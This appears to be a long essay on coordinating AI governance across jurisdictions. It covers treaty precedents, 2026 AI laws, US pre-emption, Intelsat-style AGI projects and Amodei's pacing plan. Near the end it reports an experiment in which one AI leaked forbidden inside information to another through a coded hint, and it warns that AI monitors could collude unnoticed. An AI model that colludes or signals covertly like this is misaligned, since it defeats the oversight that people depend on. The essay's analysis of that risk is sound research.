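The treaty worked more like the coordinated rise than like a uniform rule. Rich countries eventually agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996, while poorer ones had until 2010. Rich countries also paid into a fund that has given poorer ones several billion dollars for new equipment. These terms reduced the number of countries that would lose by joining.

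Trade restrictions countered the incentive to stay out. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later restricted trade with them in products such as refrigerators. In the bottom row of the table, a trade penalty worth more than 4.5 would leave a country better off complying than cheating. The penalty also grew as more countries joined, because each new member left those outside with one fewer customer.

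Members mostly treated failure to comply as a problem to fix. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline. The others restricted its exports of the gases and helped pay to close the factories that made them, which stopped production in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

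Advanced AI lacks several of the features that made the CFC treaty possible. Anyone with the right instruments could measure CFCs in the air, a few companies made most of them, and those companies could sell the substitutes. No country expected CFCs to give it a military lead. The most advanced AI chips do, however, come from very few suppliers.

### How a standard outlives its usefulness

A common standard may persist after people know of a better one. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built Britain's Great Western Railway with rails just over seven feet apart, and in official trials in 1845 his trains were faster and steadier than those on the narrower gauge. But the narrower gauge already had about seven times as many miles of track. Parliament made it the standard for most new lines in 1846, and the Great Western converted its last broad-gauge track in 1892.

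An example shows why no country wants to be the first to adopt a better rule. Ten countries share an old rule. A new rule is worth 3 more to each country, but each loses 1 for every other country whose rule differs from its own. A country that switches alone gains 3 but loses 9, while if all ten switch, each gains 3 and loses nothing. Once four have switched, each of the others does better by switching too, so the difficulty is getting the first four to switch.

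The drafters of a standard may also fail to foresee a new problem. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the replacement of CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members did not agree to phase them down until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. The treaty lets members vote to speed up the schedule for gases already on its list, and the vote binds everyone. Hydrofluorocarbons were not on the list, so the change needed an amendment that each country had to ratify.

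### One institution or many

Cihon and colleagues drew on the history of trade, climate and arms agreements to ask whether one international body should govern AI. They found that political power, cost and participation favour a central body. But such bodies are slow, and it is hard to combine strict rules with wide membership, which favours separate bodies. Coordination and the choice of forum could favour either approach.

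| Consideration | For one central body | For many separate bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Can influence states and rival organisations | No single body dominates |
| Cost and participation | Fewer meetings, which helps poor countries and charities | Little advantage |
| Speed and flexibility | Can look ahead on everyone's behalf | Quicker to set up, and all must fail for the system to fail |
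| Breadth or depth | May have to weaken its rules to attract members | Powerful states can join some agreements and skip others |
| Choice of forum | Stops states from taking disputes wherever they expect to win | Lets frustrated states leave a deadlocked forum |
| Coordination | Fewer contradictory rules | Bodies may adjust to each other and try new approaches |

Trade negotiations show that agreement takes longer when more parties are involved. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over AI to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and because companies know more than governments.

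Leaving a deadlocked forum can work. When arms talks at the United Nations failed to ban landmines, a group of states negotiated a treaty banning them elsewhere and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. But powerful states use the same tactic. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from one United Nations body to another and then into the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite protests from developing countries.

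The choice between breadth and depth has the same cause as the laxer country's refusal in the model. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement dropped most binding obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still left.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than the present patchwork, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest regular renegotiation and expiry dates, and want researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies contradict each other or leave gaps. They rely on illustrative cases rather than a systematic comparison. The WTO, which they cite as a powerful central body, now better supports their warning about brittle institutions. Its appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked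 the appointment of judges.

### AI law at the end of 2026

The European Union has the most extensive common rules. Its AI Act covers 27 countries and sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed much of the rest of the Act. The law firm Cooley lists the current dates for those rules.

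| Obligation | When it applies |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
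| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems' output is used there. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

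National enforcement is weaker. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) notes that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. So even where countries share one law, the protection people get may depend on where they live.

China's AI rules focus mainly on the content AI produces. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), an article by the law student Aryan Sharma, describes how companies must moderate content in advance and label synthetic media. Officials have wide discretion in applying the rules, which may reduce lawsuits but increase the risk of selective enforcement. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires labels, and it requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems.

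The United States has no comparable national law, and several states have written their own. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

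### The American dispute over pre-emption

Whether Congress should override, or *pre-empt*, such laws is a domestic version of Oates's question. In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order the next month created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

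In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy lawyer Alan Butler argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were still suing over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a narrower one based on giving people notice.

Congress does have the power, and its members have tried several wordings. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft from June 2026 that would have restricted state laws for three years. A campaigner quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon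 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding to a developer's duties in those areas. In November one of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

In the model, a minimum standard can raise average welfare when a uniform one at the same level would lower it. Suppose the two places in the earlier example are American states, *s* is 3, and Congress sets a strictness of 5. If states may be stricter, the laxer state rises from 3 to 5, the stricter one stays at 7, and average welfare increases by 2. If both must adopt exactly 5, average welfare falls by 2.

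The model omits the cost of following many sets of rules, which is the main argument for pre-emption. If each set costs a company $200,000 a year, twenty sets cost $4 million. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 40 percent for one that takes in $10 million. The argument is strong for rules that cover everybody who uses AI, but much weaker for New York's law, which exempts companies small enough to struggle with the cost.

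### The United Nations panel and dialogue

At the global level, governments have so far agreed to share evidence and to talk. The United Nations describes its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but may get it too late to act. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to compare the results of different national laws before choosing one.

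Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva a few days later, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for an inclusive global system and for practical measures in place of abstract ethics. They adopted no binding rules. The next session will be held in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

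A shared panel may still be useful without a shared rule. In the model, it could help each country judge its own *t* and see how much it depends on the others. It cannot remove a country's temptation to leave the work to the others. The strongest AI power also may not want a common rule. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November.

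### What has happened so far

Relocation is the least visible of the predicted effects. UNU and Völkerrechtsblog both warn of regulatory arbitrage, but neither names an AI developer that has moved to escape regulation. The AI Act gives companies little reason to move, because it applies to all who supply the European market, wherever they are based. It is also too early to judge, since most of the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. For comparison, battery recyclers sent their work to Mexico only after the stricter American standard was in place.

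Delays are much easier to find. According to Cooley, the EU postponed its high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards companies would need to prove compliance were not ready. Companies have also released products later in Europe. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later, and Apple blamed an EU competition law. A delay protects Europeans from early faults and lets them see how others fare, but it also makes them wait longer for useful products.

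Most copying has been among American states. Before signing New York's bill in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Illinois law and the federal bill contain the same basic duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and both add audits.

Rules on labelling AI-generated content have converged across very different political systems. China's took effect in September 2025, South Korea's in January 2026 and the EU's in August 2026. The Brussels effect cannot explain this order, because China's rules took effect first. All three governments faced the same surge in deepfakes, and labelling is an obvious response. Labels may also serve different purposes, helping European voters spot fakes and Chinese officials trace who made them.

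Colorado weakened its law and the EU postponed part of its own, but California, New York and Illinois added duties for the largest developers, and the EU added a ban. This record does not fit a simple race to the bottom. The clearest pressure on Colorado came from lawsuits, including one by the federal government. Competition among states for companies that could relocate may also have mattered, but there is less evidence of it.

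### Danger or normal condition

In an essay for UNU, Marwala warns that fragmentation is dangerous. If one country requires strict stress tests of advanced models and another does not, companies can gain a competitive advantage by avoiding safety rules. Only large firms can afford lawyers for dozens of regimes, and countries may distrust technology from places with weaker rules. The essay offers no data for these claims, though the battery case shows that the mechanism is real.

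The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* advises against waiting for a global system and expects the important decisions to come from the banks, hospitals and city governments that use AI. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that officials and experts at a meeting mostly agreed that the growing number of rules is not itself a problem. Laws can differ and still be compatible, for example if governments share definitions and recognise each other's tests. Some participants warned that harmonisation could drift towards the lowest common denominator, in which case a common rule would do worse than local ones.

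The two sides are partly talking about different uses of AI. When a hospital in Lyon uses a faulty diagnostic system, nearly all the victims are its own patients, so *s* is small and France can reasonably choose different rules from Japan. Marwala's example of stress tests concerns advanced models, whose failures could harm people everywhere. If such a model helped someone engineer a virus, other countries' safety rules would offer little protection, so *s* would be very large. It would also be very large if laboratories were racing and each took less care because its rivals did.

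The case for common rules is strongest for a few severe dangers and weak for most everyday uses. The EU's AI Act covers both in one law. That makes sense within a single market, where companies want one set of rules, but the Act would be a poor model for a treaty among countries that agree on much less.

### Whose values become the standard

The model assumes that every country benefits when the others become stricter. This may not hold when people disagree about values, because rules can be ranked on a single scale of strictness only if people agree about what they want to prevent. China's rules on political content, for example, are strict, but few people elsewhere would feel safer if their own government adopted them.

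Global rules have sometimes imposed one culture's judgement on another. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs required countries to abolish the chewing of coca leaf within 25 years. Andean peoples had chewed it for thousands of years, much as others drink coffee. Bolivia left the convention in 2012 and rejoined a year later with an exception for traditional use. Fifteen countries objected, far fewer than the third of members needed to block the exception.

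Technical standards can have a similar effect with less publicity. Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe worried that standards written for the AI Act might become global in practice, although organisations outside the EU have little say in them. They also disagreed about whether standards should include human rights. Some thought political content would destroy the agreement that makes standards useful, while others thought engineers cannot avoid such questions and should at least follow international law.

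That a rule came from one culture is not enough reason to reject it. Britain forced much of the world to give up the slave trade, partly out of self-interest, and hardly anyone now wishes it had respected local custom. But the slaves were victims who had not consented, whereas an adult who chewed coca leaf in Bolivia harmed no one abroad. The governments that wanted to ban chewing were worried about cocaine, which smugglers carried across borders. They could have restricted exports without banning chewing.

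## How a common minimum can be combined with local variety

A *common minimum* is a short list of rules that bind every jurisdiction, while each decides everything else for itself. A treaty that banned cocaine exports but let Bolivia make its own rules on coca chewing would have been a small example.

Writers who disagree about central power still come close to supporting a common minimum with local variety. Scott Alexander designed his islands for as much variety as possible, but still gave their shared government an army and power over pollution. Buterin distrusts central power but would accept an emergency limit on AI chips. Bostrom sees more merit in a singleton and thinks one could contain enormous variety. Hanson is the main exception, and his objection to powerful central bodies would apply even to one that enforced only a short list of rules. The others disagree mostly about how long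 the list should be and who should enforce it.

### Which rules belong on the list

A common minimum that covered every cross-border effect would cover almost everything, since even a town's choice of heating fuel slightly changes world prices. By Oates's reasoning, a rule belongs in the minimum when the harm abroad is large compared with the disagreement about how to prevent it. The case for including it is stronger if one careless country could cause the harm and the others could not repair it.

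| | Engineered pathogens | AI training that could cause a global disaster | Family law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other countries | Possibly millions of deaths | Possibly everyone | Small, with a few exceptions |
| Disagreement | Little | Little about the goal, much about the size of the danger | Deep |
| Common rule | Licences for the riskiest experiments, and checks on DNA orders | Tests and inspections for the largest training runs | Which country's courts decide a case |
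| Local choice | How to fund and organise research | What chatbots may say, and how schools and hospitals use AI | Marriage, divorce and inheritance |

Pathogens are the easiest case. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Many do so voluntarily, but someone who wants to build a virus needs to find only one company that doesn't check.

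AI training is harder to sort because nobody can reliably tell beforehand which training runs are dangerous. Lawmakers tend to use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, although better methods may later produce the same abilities with less computation.

Family law is mostly local, but a parent may take a child abroad to find a friendlier court. Under a 1980 Hague convention, which about a hundred countries have joined, the child normally returns to the country where they were living, and that country's courts decide custody. Members can keep different custody laws while following a common rule about which country's courts decide.

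Many writers' lists include some wrongs that cross no border. Rawls, for example, would have allowed other peoples to intervene against the Khmer Rouge, even though most of its victims were Cambodians. The argument for intervening rests on the victims' rights rather than on harm to other countries, so it brings back some of the disputes about values that a short list would otherwise avoid.

### Overlapping authorities

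Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage a common resource when no single body is in charge. In 1961 her husband Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, had called such arrangements *polycentric*, meaning that many decision-making centres overlap and adjust to one another.

One of her cases was the West Basin, a body of groundwater near Los Angeles. By the 1940s cities, water companies and refineries were pumping out so much that seawater was seeping in. Each user would have gained by pumping as before while the others cut back. They formed an association and took the dispute to court, and in 1955 most of them agreed to limits. A court-appointed watermaster published how much each user pumped. A separate public district taxed pumping to pay for replacement water, and the county injected fresh water along the coast to hold back the sea.

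In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that arrangements for managing shared resources tend to last when the users help write the rules, the monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small. Large systems work better when they consist of smaller ones that keep their own rules.

This approach suits problems in which every contribution helps. Ostrom argued in 2009 that cities and regions need not wait for a world climate treaty, because each tonne of carbon they save reduces warming. But if one country in a hundred runs its laboratories carelessly, strict laboratories in the other 99 cannot make up for it. Starting with small penalties also makes little sense when an accident could kill millions. And the West Basin's users could rely on a California court to bind a city that refused to sign.

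Ostrom and four colleagues acknowledged the difficulty of scaling up in a 1999 article in *Science*, noting that people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, whereas humanity has only one globe to experiment on.

### Federations with weaker rules at the top

Goldstein and Salib imagine something similar for a future civilisation spread across space. Some planets would govern themselves with little outside input, while large regions would share basic rules for peaceful relations. Wider levels of government would impose weaker requirements. A planet might regulate schools and wages, for example, while the widest level dealt only with war and a few shared dangers.

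A weaker top level of governance could have fewer rules or softer ones. A common minimum needs few rules at the top, but that level needs a strong ability to enforce them, because only the widest level can deal with a threat such as a self-replicating weapon.

Goldstein and Salib also worry about voting. People can make AI systems quickly and shape their preferences, so if every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. A member of a federation could use the same method to outvote the others. Suppose two members have 100 million voters each, and one also admits a million AI voters whose number doubles every month. After ten months, that member has about 1.1 billion voters, or 92 percent of the total.

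Their remedies include capping the AI share of the vote and denying the vote to AI systems that only do what an owner wants. Some decisions could also lie beyond the reach of any majority, as the American Bill of Rights tries to ensure. But if a federation counts votes by population, its members need a common rule about who counts as a voter, even though that question looks as local as family law.

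### The Intelsat model

Forethought recommends fixed voting weights for an international AGI project partly for this reason. Giving every country an equal vote would also avoid the problem, but it would give each person in about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. However, fixed weights may match the members' populations less and less well over time.

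The main precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone. It shared the project largely to win over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

Under the interim agreements, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so some European support was necessary. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the support of partners with 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches. Europe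 could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members decided most things unanimously, and their satellites covered every continent by 1969.

The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick deal on favourable terms. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

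Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AGI. MacAskill, who wrote it, calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, which would hire companies to do the work. Countries outside the project would be in "good standing" if they agreed not to train such models.

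| Who holds the shares | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that invest | 23% |

Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could decide them alone. The most important ones, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States and all the other founders together would hold 67 percent of the votes, barely enough. Everyone except the United States would together hold 48 percent, so they could pass nothing without it.

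The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it seems. Only countries would vote, so if companies bought the last 23 percent of shares, America's 52 percent would carry 67.5 percent of the votes (52 out of 77). It could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, unless the treaty also fixed its share of the votes. The only real check would be the need for five other founders to agree.

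The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and using the model would require the consent of six founders. But if any one government could use the switches, the most pessimistic founder could stop the project alone.

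MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country, partly because they think it is more feasible. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, whereas expanding from there to all of humanity multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison doesn't account for differences between people. The World Values Survey suggests that people outside the coalition may hold many of the values missing within it.

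### Communities that write their own AI rules

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, would start with local communities. Tang applies to AI the principle of *subsidiarity*, that a decision belongs to the smallest body able to make it well. Each community would have modest AI systems accountable to it, instead of one powerful system with one set of values serving everyone.

An early tool for this is gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 after working with ROOST, a non-profit that builds online safety tools. A community writes its rules in plain language, and the model checks messages against them. If members change their minds, they can edit the rules without training a new model, which makes mistakes easier to correct once members notice them.

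Subsidiarity does not settle disputes between communities. Suppose one community allows its AI to recruit teenagers from a neighboring community whose rules forbid it. Each AI follows its own community's rules correctly, so someone else has to decide whose rules apply. Local rules also would not help if an AI had persuaded its whole community to accept cruelty. And if the same company's model interprets every community's rules, the communities may differ less in their thinking than in their written rules.

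Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter on how humans and AI systems could live together, bases its approach on voluntary cooperation. It compares civilisation to a superintelligence that already serves people fairly well because it coordinates many specialists without making them agree on goals. New AI systems could join on the same terms, and each would keep the others in check. The chapter's model is the American constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another. It argues that protection against tyranny is worth the delays this causes.

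The chapter also warns that the mere belief that someone is about to build an all-powerful AI could start a war, since rivals would have a reason to attack first. This risk applies to MacAskill and Hadshar's project as well as to a company or country acting alone.

The chapter suggests that interested parties could write safety standards and hold one another to them. Developers would test their models privately and share only the results, which would protect their trade secrets. The idea draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's *regulatory markets*, though in her version governments license the private regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. Without government backing, the standards would not bind a developer that refused to take part.

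AI systems that are supposed to check each other might also collude unnoticed against the people who rely on them, which would make checks and balances work poorly. In one experiment that the chapter describes, an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. It hinted at the bad news by mentioning clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood and changed its investment advice.

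### Amodei's plan for pacing AI

A current dispute shows how much a common minimum for AI might include. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and a broader power to pace development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that other proposals followed within hours.

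| Who proposed it | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister | Keep humans in control of AI |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Prove their safeguards work before AI passes each agreed level of ability |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Follow all five elements, and stop training or releasing a model if the government orders it |

Burnham's single principle would be the easiest for countries to sign and the hardest to check, because each country could interpret "control" differently. Amodei's list is easier to check but gives countries more to disagree about.

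The speed limit, the newest element, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new model before using it to develop the next one. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each generation depended on the last and no useful work happened during the wait.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
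| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

The wait makes little difference until development is fast, when it makes a large one. The actual effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company evidently values caution but will not accept all the disadvantages of caution alone, which is the usual argument for a common rule.

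David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading firms shape its rules to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits, while small companies with many specialised models cannot. In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

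Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate, a training run that costs $10 million today could cost between $33,000 and $1.7 million in ten years, and many small firms could afford that. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly or, like New York, exempt companies below a certain revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones people can download and alter. A law that covers only the largest companies would leave those models unregulated even if they prove dangerous.

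The charge of capture applies more to audits and evaluators than to the waiting period, which most burdens whoever is ahead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection to Amodei's earlier proposals. Amodei had compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors, but banks obey supervisors because the state can punish them. Amodei now agrees at least that voluntary promises are not enough and wants the rules in law.

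Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained two weeks before the new essay that nobody had said what pacing would mean or how to enforce it. The waiting period is a partial answer, but the broader power to pace development still needs a definition and a Congress willing to pass it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the chances of passage to improve when Democrats take control in January, though the White House may resist.

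Even if Congress passed the whole plan, it would be an American rule, not yet a common minimum. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

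### Enforcing the minimum without a ruler

The thirteen American states first tried a very weak central government. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states paid less than half of what it requested. The constitution that replaced the Articles in 1789 let the federal government tax and prosecute individuals directly. That solved the problem by creating a sovereign authority over the states, and in the 1860s the federal government fought a war to stop eleven states from leaving.

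The European Union enforces common rules without an army, and it relies on national courts and officials to apply most of its law. In 2021 its top court fined Poland €1 million a day over a disciplinary body for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from funds it owed the country, and Poland abolished the body in 2022. Financial penalties work less well against powerful members. In 2003 France and Germany broke the limits on government deficits, and the other finance ministers let them avoid penalties.

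The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. This separation keeps the agency from ruling over states, but it also means that violations may be detected and go unpunished. In 1992, the agency's inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

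Splitting control of the AI itself, as in MacAskill's plan, might let members act faster than the Security Council. Nobody would need to invade a country that broke the rules if the others could withhold their parts of the model. But this protection lasts only until one member copies the complete model or builds another.

### Keeping the list short

A rule about spillovers can expand to cover almost anything. The American Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce between states. In 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power covered Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown 23 acres of wheat when his federal allowance was about 11. Filburn used most of the extra wheat on his own farm. The Court reasoned that he would otherwise have bought some, and that many farmers like him could together affect the national price. The Court next struck down a law for exceeding the commerce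 power in 1995.

Europe's governments gave national parliaments a way to object to a proposed EU law if they think members could handle the matter themselves. If parliaments with a third of the votes object, the Commission has to reconsider the proposal. Parliaments reached that threshold only three times in the first fifteen years. The Commission withdrew one of the three proposals but denied that it had overstepped.

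Switzerland has a stronger barrier to expanding central power. The federal government has only the powers that the constitution lists, and adding one requires a majority of voters both nationwide and in more than half of the cantons (states). The list has still grown a great deal since 1848, but voters approved each addition. A world agreement could similarly name particular dangers, such as pathogens above a certain risk, and require a double vote for every addition. This would slow the response to new dangers, as the members of the Montreal Protocol found with hydrofluorocarbons.

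### Expiry dates and renegotiation

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless people renew it. Switzerland's federal income tax began as a wartime levy and still has an expiry date. In 2018, 84 percent of voters voted to extend the government's right to collect it until 2035. The tax has lasted, but the clause regularly gives voters a chance to end it.

Letting a rule expire is riskier when the rule prevents a catastrophe. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran out in February 2026 before the two countries had agreed on a successor. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had faced a similar deadline in 1995, when the treaty was 25 years old. They extended it indefinitely, but in doing so the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best opportunity to demand that the others disarm.

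Intelsat's founders promised to agree on new terms later instead of setting an expiry date. The United States accepted a smaller role partly because it wanted the network to be popular and needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. MacAskill's draft treaty would require a permanent agreement within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the AGI project might be a de facto world government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and the country with the most votes would have little reason to give them up.

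One possible safeguard is to make the strongest member lose power if a new agreement is delayed. The treaty could keep the safety rules in force after the deadline but reduce America's 52 percent share by two points for each year without a new agreement. After one year, the United States would no longer have a majority by itself. Even this safeguard would work only if the other founders' switches and keys still worked.

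### States that gain by staying out

Rhode Island refused to join the United States under the new constitution. In May 1790 the Senate voted to cut off trade with it, and within two weeks the state ratified by 34 votes to 32. Rhode Island was tiny and surrounded on land by its neighbours, but this kind of pressure works poorly on a large country that can trade elsewhere. India tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from their trade restrictions.

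The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did not harm Intelsat, because two satellite networks can operate side by side. An outsider that trained dangerous AI could harm everybody, so an AI agreement needs much wider membership than Intelsat did.

Forethought proposes to pay countries for staying out of the race. Those in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also divide 10 percent of the project's shares, half of it equally and half by population. If 150 countries with a total of six billion people took part, a country of 200 million would get 0.2 percent. If the project were worth $50 trillion, that stake would be worth $100 billion, or $500 per person. That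 stake would not bring a seat on the governing board, which requires an investment of more than 1 percent.

A country able to build its own AGI would probably want more than that, and the promise of sovereignty may be worth less than the money. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Governments outside an AGI project will remember this, and some may ask for a set of the switches.
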